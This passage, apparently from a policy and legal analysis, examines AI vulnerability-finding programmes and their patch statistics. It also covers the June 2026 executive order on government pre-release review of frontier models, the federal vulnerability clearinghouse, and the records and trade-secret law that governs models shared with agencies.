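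Anthropic had not replied to the magazine by publication, but its own dashboard showed a higher count on the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). In *Glasswing*, written for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) explains that the 217 are only the findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, although Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the patches.

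The choice of denominator affects the repair rate even more. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Poireault instead divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines those findings as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it. They therefore include suspected flaws that maintainers had not been told about and could not fix.

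The share of reported flaws that have been patched is still low. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. The share patched has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of these reports are recent. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 2,096 flaws marked as reported, so over half of the unpatched ones were added in the following two months, and the customary 90 days may not have passed for them. That period has passed for the flaws Anthropic reported in the spring.

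Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he treats their increase from 2 to 1,670 as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of its own findings. The increase still reflects badly on Anthropic, because it shows that the company had counted many flaws twice.

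His doubts about accuracy deserve more weight. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, or 17% of the total, and they prioritized findings that looked serious. The rate also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports, nearly two thirds, to maintainers without that outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Some of the unpatched reports are therefore false alarms.

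According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is only one of 680 projects and is unusually well examined, so its results can't be assumed to represent the rest. But volunteers have to spend time ruling out each false alarm. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche".

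Part of the delay is on Anthropic's side. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers cannot use the head start to fix these flaws until they are told about them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also blames the limits of human review.

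The best evidence for Glasswing may be missing from the ledger, which covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned but not what Microsoft or Cisco found and repaired in their own products. In May Anthropic said that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla controls its own code and pays people to fix it, so it could repair flaws soon after finding them, which is how giving defenders access first is meant to work. But Anthropic has not published how many of the ten thousand flaws its partners fixed, and the partners have no shared ledger where anyone could look up the number.

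The repair figures also do not show whether attackers would otherwise have used these flaws. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Defenders may have fixed the others first, or few of the flaws may have been worth an attacker's effort. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out. That may explain its sharp tone, but it does not make its counts wrong.

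### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI, by contrast, began with applications from individuals. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April added tiers for people willing to prove that they did defensive work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Companies could request access for a whole team. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, under the name Daybreak, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

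Individuals and organisations still apply separately. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and planned work, and it restricts access to internal use, so a security firm cannot build the model into a product for its customers. The company has moved closer to Anthropic's original approach for its strongest model. When it announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it initially limited access to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*.

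An identity check suits freelance researchers, who find many flaws and have no employer to vouch for them. But it only confirms who someone is, and a criminal can have a valid passport. A company has more records to check, such as its registration, certificates and past clients, and more to lose from misuse. Both developers now vet individuals and organisations, and Anthropic reserves its more dangerous tiers for organisations.

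Anthropic and OpenAI also treat rejected applicants differently. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days with better evidence, and gives those who qualify only for a lower tier that access while it considers the rest of their request. At OpenAI, one applicant posted a reply from customer support in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Support said that verification allowed no retries or appeals, and that staff could not override or explain a result. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user said that an e-mail told them to contact support about an error, but support said it could not help. These are two customers' accounts of an automated check, and OpenAI may have changed the process since. Anthropic's rules are more lenient, but they do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company either.

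### The seller as gatekeeper

Anthropic had reasons unrelated to security to favour some applicants. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that did not get the model in April. Early access gave them months to improve their products, at Anthropic's expense while the credits lasted. Admission also has value as advertising. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) is a news story about the security company's acceptance into the Cyber Verification Program.

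None of this shows that Anthropic chose badly. Any list of the organisations whose software matters most would have included Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. But the eleven published names can't show whether Anthropic chose fairly or in its own interest, because either approach would have produced much the same names. Anthropic did not publish the rest of the list or its reasons for turning anyone down. It also decides which results to release about a project that promotes its own model.

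There is still a good case for leaving the choice with the developer. Anthropic added 150 organisations within eight weeks of the launch, whereas the federal framework still had no established criteria for trusted partners in October. The developer sees how customers use its model, can withdraw access as soon as it detects abuse, and will take much of the blame if a customer turns out to be a criminal. Government officials have favourites too, and an applicant that one company rejects can try the other, which would not be possible if a single government office made every decision.

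These arguments are strongest in an emergency, when a quick and somewhat unfair choice may protect more people than a slow and careful one. They weaken once there is time to write rules. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. In October, Anthropic was still making the decisions, alongside the US government for the top tier.

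## The June 2026 executive order and its review process

Executive Order 14409 gave federal officials a role in decisions that Anthropic had been making on its own. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, the same day Anthropic first expanded Project Glasswing. Much of the order concerns the government's own computer defences. Section 3 sets out the review process, which instructs agencies but places no duty on any company.

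### Who designs the review and who designates a model

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War and the Homeland Security Secretary 60 days to design the process. The Secretary of War acts through the NSA Director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three had to consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the Director of NIST). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August.

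The agencies must first build a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. They then need a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department officials. Read strictly, the Director's authority covers only where the threshold lies. Cooley reads it as also covering whether a particular model reaches the threshold. That is the sensible reading, because the order names nobody else who could designate a model.

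The NSA Director does not have to consult NIST about designations, even though NIST's CAISI has experience with unreleased models. The tests also cover only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process.

Even within cybersecurity, the threshold for review is hard to set. In his part of *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen considers the definition of which models to review the order's most difficult provision. A model that seems unremarkable when tested alone may become a powerful weapon once someone connects it to other software and lets it act on real networks. He would therefore have officials judge the whole system, including the tools around the model. Too narrow a definition would let dangerous models escape review, while too broad a one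 would overload the few people able to test them. His approach is limited because customers build their own tools around a model after release, and the NSA cannot test those systems in advance.

The tests will also become outdated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that models were becoming too capable for the usual tests of their hacking ability. The order accounts for this by requiring agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, but it sets no schedule for revisions.

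### What a developer may do

The framework has to offer developers three options, and the order does not make any of them a condition of the others.

A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. Under the order, officials share the benchmark assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may be told whether its model is covered without learning how it scored. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is therefore optimistic in describing the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models".

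If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first of them. The order sets no minimum period and does not define "access", which could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale expects that companies will have to negotiate how weights and trade secrets are treated, how long access lasts and who receives it.

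The order also leaves open what officials may do with the model in that time. They could test it, use it to search federal software for flaws, or study how it might help their own hacking operations. Access must come with "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and safeguards against untrustworthy insiders. Agencies and developers still have to write these terms, and other law determines whether a company could enforce them. A company has good reason to settle the limits on use early, because a memorandum Trump issued three days after the order tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

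Finally, a developer may work with officials to select the trusted partners that get the model early. The clause on trusted partners has none of the protections just described for government access, so any security requirements for a partner such as a bank or water utility have to come from the framework or the developer's contracts.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WilmerHale concludes that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release their models to the public. That is true of the order itself, but developers' freedom in practice also depends on the government's other powers.

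### A worked example

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron and asks on 1 February 2027 whether the order covers it. The order sets no deadline for a reply. The NSA Director answers on 15 February that it does, and the company decides to take part. The company plans to give Heron to trusted partners on 31 March, so the government can have access to it from 1 March.

During March officials test the model, and the company and the government agree on a list of hospitals, banks and utilities. These organisations receive Heron on 31 March and start searching their own software for flaws. The company wants to give them six weeks, so it opens Heron to ordinary customers on 12 May, 72 days after the government first got the model.

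The order limits only the first 30 of those days. Section 3 doesn't set the time between the partners' access and general release, so the partners' six weeks could be two weeks or six months. Several news reports don't distinguish release to partners from general release. The Record described the review as taking place within 30 days of release to the public, and Scientific American wrote of up to 30 days to assess models "before they are released". If the 30 days were counted back from Heron's general release, the government would get the model on 12 April, 12 days after the partners. The Washington Times (2026) correctly placed the period before release to other trusted partners.

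The reporters' mistake is understandable because many models have no partner stage. The order does not explain how to count the 30 days for a company that goes straight from testing to general release. Agencies would have to decide, and the natural answer is to count back from that release. A model that a company uses only internally has no release date to count from. The America First Policy Institute wants to require disclosure of any system that reaches the state of the art on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. This would close the gap but make the process much less voluntary.

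### The postponed May draft

The administration had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken shortly before with Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March.

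The draft, which leaked, allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a CNN report carried by KION. Trump approved the order on the evening of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days, as people involved told the reporters of *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. For Heron, with the partners' six weeks unchanged, the three lengths would work out as follows:

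| Maximum government access | Government gets Heron | Trusted partners get it | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some companies' preference) | 1 March | 15 March | 26 April |
| 30 days (signed order) | 1 March | 31 March | 12 May |
| 90 days (May draft) | 1 March | 30 May | 11 July |

The final order otherwise differs little from the draft. The full draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* already contained the classified benchmark, the NSA Director's role, the joint choice of partners and the disclaimer about licensing. The one other notable difference, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), is that agencies now consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of consulting NIST's Director directly. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance,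 called the final order "practically the same document" and a minor win for the industry.

Officials may have had practical reasons to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A ready-made benchmark does not take three months to run, and the longer period might have overwhelmed the testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, 90-day reviews would put about six models in the queue at any time, and 30-day reviews about two. The law firm Jones Walker therefore seems to go too far when it argues that officials would not have given up two thirds of the time if they had believed it was important for safety. The shorter period does the most harm when testers find a serious problem, because the developer then has to fix the model and the testers have to check the fix.

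The change did not settle an objection about other countries. Axios's source had asked whether a company that gave Washington a model for 90 days could share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The signed order does not mention allies. If Britain's AI Security Institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it may have to wait up to 30 days for a model it could previously test alongside the Americans.

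### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order deals with fixing software flaws, which Glasswing had shown was slower than finding them. It gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop different teams from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches.

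The White House (2026) launched the vulnerability clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. These go to VINCE, a platform run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software will analyse and rank the reports (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). The most important reports then go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can arrange fixes and disclosure with the makers of the affected software.

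A trusted partner uses a covered model to find flaws in widely used software, and the clearinghouse gets them repaired before attackers have an equally capable model. Ferren, in his half of the Council on Foreign Relations piece, calls the order an attempt to create a "window of opportunity" for defenders. But the order does not explicitly connect partner access to the clearinghouse. It does not require trusted partners to report what they find, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the clearinghouse and the model framework as separate programmes. The order also leaves open whether the small hospitals, banks and utilities it is meant to help must become trusted partners before they can use a covered model.

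Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value". She doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts and warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to software makers. He thought the government would be more useful if it told organisations which flaws matter and what to do about them.

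A store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack a thousand separate projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The risk is serious, and it grows as the clearinghouse succeeds, because a database that receives more reports is worth more to a thief.

Treasury's leading role puzzled people in the industry even before the order, since CISA and NIST usually do this work. Treasury has some connection to the subject because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Ferren suggests another reason, that Treasury may be one of the few departments with capacity left. CISA had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But Treasury's capacity is also limited. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department did not specifically request money for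 the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### What the order leaves undefined

The order offers the framework to "AI developers" and does not define them by size, nationality or type of product. The White House's first invitations, to a briefing on the draft in May, were also fairly broad, though they did not set rules for eligibility. The companies at the briefing included OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a start-up that works on open-weight models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

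Nothing in Section 3 excludes open-weight models. Their developers could give the government 30 days of access before publishing the weights, and could let trusted partners start work before publication too. But defenders lose their head start once the weights are public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the completed framework, which the White House has not published, states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

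Foreign developers could in principle volunteer too, but a Chinese company has little reason to show an unreleased model to the NSA. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. The NSA could still download a Chinese open-weight model and run its benchmark, as CAISI has done with its own tests. But calling the model "covered" would have no effect under Section 3, because the remaining steps all need the developer's cooperation. This matters for the whole scheme because Ferren expects other models to match the leaders' hacking abilities soon, and researchers have already reproduced some of Mythos's methods with open-weight systems.

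The order is equally vague about how to choose trusted partners. It gives two purposes, to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The second clearly covers a power company, but the first is so broad that almost any technology firm could claim to serve it. The order does not set a number of partners, require reasons for rejections, or specify who decides when the developer and officials disagree. The White House fact sheet states that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, nevertheless warned that the power to help select partners would let officials pick winners and losers, and that the organisations left out might be less prepared for new attacks.

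The hardest question is what a developer must do after a bad test result. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the day before the cancelled ceremony that the order would postpone this question, and the signed version did. If testers discover that Heron can break into power stations unaided, Section 3 does not require the company to repair the model, delay it or even reply. The Brennan Center raises two related cases. The testers may not have finished when the 30 days end, or they may disagree with the developer about how serious a flaw is. In either case, the developer can apparently release the model, though the government might respond with some other legal power.

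Under the order, a company deciding whether to volunteer cannot find out what it is risking, and the worst result may come from a model it has already spent a great deal of money to train. Leaving the consequences open can be defended, because the agencies had never run such a review and a fixed list of consequences might have deterred companies from taking part.

A developer that disagrees with a designation has no obvious remedy either, since the order provides no appeal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also points to the secret record, the undefined standard and the lack of any deadline for officials to respond. The formal harm is small because a company can ignore the designation and release its model anyway. The harm grows if customers, insurers or government buyers start to treat "covered" as a warning. A company might also want the label and fail to get it, because an official finding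 that a model is too good at hacking for immediate release makes the model easy to advertise to security firms.

### The dispute over a secret threshold

The best argument for classifying the benchmark is that publishing the test questions could help the attackers the order is meant to stop and make the scores unreliable. Realistic hacking tests may involve unpatched flaws or techniques that American agencies use themselves, and published questions can end up in training data. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it. Secrecy reduces these risks and lets the NSA replace an outdated test without a long public consultation.

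These reasons apply much less to the kinds of capability that trigger a designation. Knowing that the NSA worries about models that can break into a network without human help would not teach anyone how to build one. Britain's AI Security Institute has already published its results for Mythos. A commentary on Tech Policy Press in August accepted that some technical details should stay classified, but asked for unclassified statements of the relevant capabilities, the standard of evidence and how the NSA Director decides. A developer could then make a reasonable guess about whether its own model would be designated, and Congress could judge whether the category was too broad.

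A Semafor columnist was less concerned. He agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But he suspected that the government had little to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is as young as aviation was in the 1920s. Nguyen similarly writes that the national security community has no established methods for this work. If they are right, that is a reason to show more of the tests to outside researchers, who could find mistakes while few companies depend on the results.

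Secrecy also lets officials change the threshold without outsiders noticing. They might lower it because a new attack alarmed them, or raise it because a favoured company complained about delay. If the NSA designated Heron but not a rival's similar model, Heron's developer could not tell whether the rival's model had scored lower or the rival had more political influence.

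## The law that protects a proprietary model in government hands

The protections promised in Executive Order 14409 are not enforceable, so a developer that gives the government an unreleased model has to rely on statutes and contracts. The statutes protect a company's secrets fairly well from the press and rivals. They do much less to limit what officials do with a model, so the developer has to negotiate most of those limits.

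### Public requests for records

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. To be withheld, a developer's material must fit one of the exemptions Congress wrote, and a general promise of secrecy in an executive order is not one of them.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy. The NSA's benchmark and its scores would probably qualify, and judges seldom overrule a decision to classify. But a company's own papers do not become classified just because the NSA has received them, since officials can generally classify only information the government owns, produces or controls.

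Exemption 4 matters most for a company's own material. It covers trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person", which includes a company, and is privileged or confidential. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington defines a trade secret narrowly, as something directly connected to making a product. That court refused to treat an airbag's features and performance as trade secrets. By the same reasoning, the method for training a model should count as a trade secret, but the model's score on a hacking test probably should not. To be protected, the score would have to qualify as confidential commercial information.

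The Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold companies' information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops received in food stamps. Under a 1974 test, agencies usually withheld such figures by showing that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

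The Court's words "at least" leave open whether a company needs the assurance. The federal trial court in Washington has treated a missing assurance as only one factor, while other decisions have assumed that companies need one. Officials can give an assurance by implication, but courts have held that a company loses its claim when the agency has announced that it will publish the information. A developer is therefore safer getting the assurance in writing before it hands anything over.

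The company also has to treat the material as secret. Courts have looked at whether a company limits access among its staff, marks documents as confidential and makes people sign nondisclosure agreements. Agencies have lost cases because they relied on unsworn letters or on their own impression of what an industry keeps private. Harm to the company still matters, because agencies must now show that release would foreseeably damage an interest that the exemption protects. Courts disagree about how much damage is enough.

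Exemptions 3 and 5 also matter here. Exemption 3 covers records "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute", according to the text of FOIA in a *Statutory Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court. Congress can use it to protect a whole class of information in advance. Exemption 5 covers certain memoranda within and between agencies, according to Environmental Law Reporter's (2011) summary of the Act. An official's draft advice on whether a model is dangerous would be a typical example.

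### Penalties for officials who disclose secrets

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not forbid it to release them. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, learned through their jobs, in a way "not authorized by law". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs.

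Prosecutions under the section are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* lists two in fiscal year 2026. This may be because few officials leak company secrets, or because investigators have trouble tracing those who do. A company cannot prosecute, but since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing the company's records, which helps only if it learns of the release beforehand.

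The Act also leaves out many of the people who might work on a test. It applies to federal employees and a few other groups, including private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency, but it does not name ordinary contractors. If an agency hires a security firm to attack a model, the firm's engineers may face no penalty under the Act for describing what they saw. A nondisclosure agreement can fill that gap if it binds the individual engineers as well as the firm.

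### Research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement offers stronger protection. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code allows a federal laboratory and a company to share staff, equipment and intellectual property for a specified research project. Only the company may contribute money. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company, and this duty has no time limit.

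The statute also lets the laboratory protect information that the joint work produces from disclosure, including under FOIA, for up to five years. This applies if the information would have been a protected secret had it come from the company. The agency can allow up to 30 years for information that needs longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. Five years should be enough for most test results, since a frontier model is likely to be out of date well before then. But the laboratory doesn't have to provide this protection, so the developer should write it into the agreement.

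In return, the government gets rights in inventions made under the agreement. A company can keep the title to an invention made by its own employees, but it normally has to give the government a permanent, free licence to use the invention for research or "other Government purposes". If a developer's engineers invented a better safeguard during joint testing, agencies could use it without paying. Testing a model under the agreement does not by itself extend the licence to the model.

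This kind of agreement has to cover research or development that fits a federal laboratory's mission, so some reviews may not qualify. Joint work on new tests plainly does, but an NSA review that runs a ready-made benchmark and reports a score might not. NIST has not disclosed whether CAISI's agreements with model developers take this form.

### Threat and infrastructure information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately protects "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an attack or a newly discovered software flaw, and measures to defend against them. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the shared information is exempt from FOIA, and companies that share it have limited liability and keep any legal privilege that covers it. A developer could report an attempted theft of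 its model, or a flaw that the model found, under the law. The model's weights, or a description of how the company trained them, would not obviously qualify.

The law may lapse on 11 December 2026, when its latest extension runs out. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions, with several gaps. On 8 December House members introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will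 not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

Information that companies shared while the law was in force stays protected after the law lapses. But a developer that signs up for a year of testing cannot assume the law will cover what it shares next month.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 has no expiry date. It protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security, if they mark it with a statement claiming protection. A power company could rely on this law when reporting a weakness that a model had found in its control systems. A developer that gives its model to the NSA probably could not, because it would be giving a different kind of information to a different department.

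Neither law makes the information secret for every purpose. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a litigant could subpoena vulnerability data that companies have given to the government's AI clearinghouse. It advises participants to check that what they share falls within the 2015 law's safe harbour.

### When the government may use a company's secrets

The most useful precedent on government use of company secrets comes from pesticide regulation. To register its products, Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data that had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. Federal law allowed the agency to use this data when considering competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

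In the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the justices agreed that the amendment protects trade secrets as property. Whether the EPA's actions amounted to a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each batch of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the agency would use or disclose the data | No |
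| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protections set out in the new law | No, if the agency kept to those limits |

Monsanto had argued that the Trade Secrets Act protected its earliest data. The Court replied that the Act punishes only unauthorised disclosure and does not assure companies that an agency won't use the data itself. This is a serious problem for an AI developer, because many of the uses it might fear, such as an intelligence agency trying out the model in its own operations, would not disclose anything.

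A developer that hands over a model without agreeing on limits is therefore in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. If it first gets a written promise that officials will use the model only for testing, it is closer to Monsanto in the middle period. If it accepts terms that reserve wider uses for the government, it will have trouble objecting to those uses later. The federal framework may contain such terms, but the government has not published it.

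An AI company could argue that it deserves more protection than Monsanto had before 1972. The Court relied partly on the pesticide industry's long history of public concern and regulation. Justice O'Connor, who dissented on this point, was "frankly puzzled" by that reasoning, according to the O'Connor Institute's text of her opinion. She pointed out that the 1972 law had not reduced regulation, so heavy regulation could not explain why Monsanto's expectations were reasonable afterwards but not before. Frontier AI has a much shorter regulatory history, and a developer that volunteers its model gets no registration in return. These are good arguments, but a company would be unwise to rely on them to protect its main product when it could ask for a written promise.

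Even a company that wins such a case may get only money. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have blocked the EPA's programme, because Monsanto could claim compensation for any taking afterwards. An AI developer could spend years arguing about the value of a model that had led its rivals for six months.

### A worked records request

Suppose a civilian agency tests Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section. The work is unclassified, and the two sides have no cooperative research agreement. The developer gives the agency API access, logs of its internal tests and a document describing Heron's safeguards, all under a written assurance of confidentiality. The agency keeps logs of its own tests. A journalist and a rival developer then each request every record about Heron.

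FOIA gives a journalist and a rival company the same right to an agency's records. The journalist may pay lower fees, but the agency cannot use the rival's wish to copy the product as a reason to refuse its request. Either can obtain anything the agency releases to the other.

The agency's FOIA office makes the first decision. Under a 1987 executive order, it generally has to warn the developer before releasing material that may be confidential and give it a chance to object. The developer should answer with a sworn statement explaining how it keeps each item private. The likely results are as follows:

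| Record | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's weights | FOIA covers records that the agency holds, and the weights are on the developer's servers | The agency has nothing to release |
| Keys and instructions for using the API | Exemption 4 | The agency withholds them |
| The developer's own test logs | Exemption 4 and *Argus Leader* | The agency withholds them if the developer has kept them private |
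| The agency's test logs | Exemption 4 is doubtful, and Exemption 5 may cover internal analysis | The agency may have to release some |
| The safeguards document | Exemption 4 | The agency withholds most of it but releases passages that the developer has already published |

If the agency refuses, the journalist or the rival can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge considers the question from the start, and the agency has to justify withholding the records. If the agency decides to release something over the developer's objection, the developer can sue to stop the release.

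The agency's logs would be the hardest to protect under Exemption 4, because information that the government generates is not "obtained from a person". The Department of Justice guide cites a 1969 case about hearing aids that government staff had tested with their own expertise and equipment. The court held that Exemption 4 did not cover the test data, because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. An agency's scores for Heron look very similar to that test data.

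Later cases help the developer. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that government inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins met Exemption 4's "person" requirement. In 2021 a trial court accepted the same argument for aviation officials' comments that would have let readers work out an aircraft maker's information. Each entry in the Heron logs might contain the agency's question, Heron's answer and the agency's score. The developer has the strongest case for withholding the answer, since it came from the company's servers, and the weakest for withholding the question. A judge might well order the agency to release only some parts.

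The safeguards document plainly came from the developer and is plainly secret, but the agency must also show that it is commercial. Courts have disagreed about similar documents. In 2018 one judge found that a company had a commercial interest in information about how it carried out its regulatory compliance programme. In 2021 another refused to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that it was closely connected to matters such as sales or profits. Heron's developer has a better case than Volkswagen, since the safeguards are part of the product it sells. But damage to the developer's reputation would not be enough to make the document commercial.

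If the NSA had run the tests instead and properly classified the logs, Exemption 1 would protect them regardless of where they came from. Under a cooperative research agreement, a laboratory could withhold qualifying results for up to five years. Congress could still ask for the records in either case, because FOIA's exemptions do not apply to it.

The journalist might learn more by asking for the agreement between the agency and the developer. In 2016 a court held that contract terms negotiated with the government were not "obtained from" the contractors, so Exemption 4 did not cover them. A list of participating developers would be harder to get. In 2015 a court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could affect them commercially. But in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that commercial consequences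 alone do not make information commercial, so a new request would have a better chance.

### What secrecy law leaves to the contract

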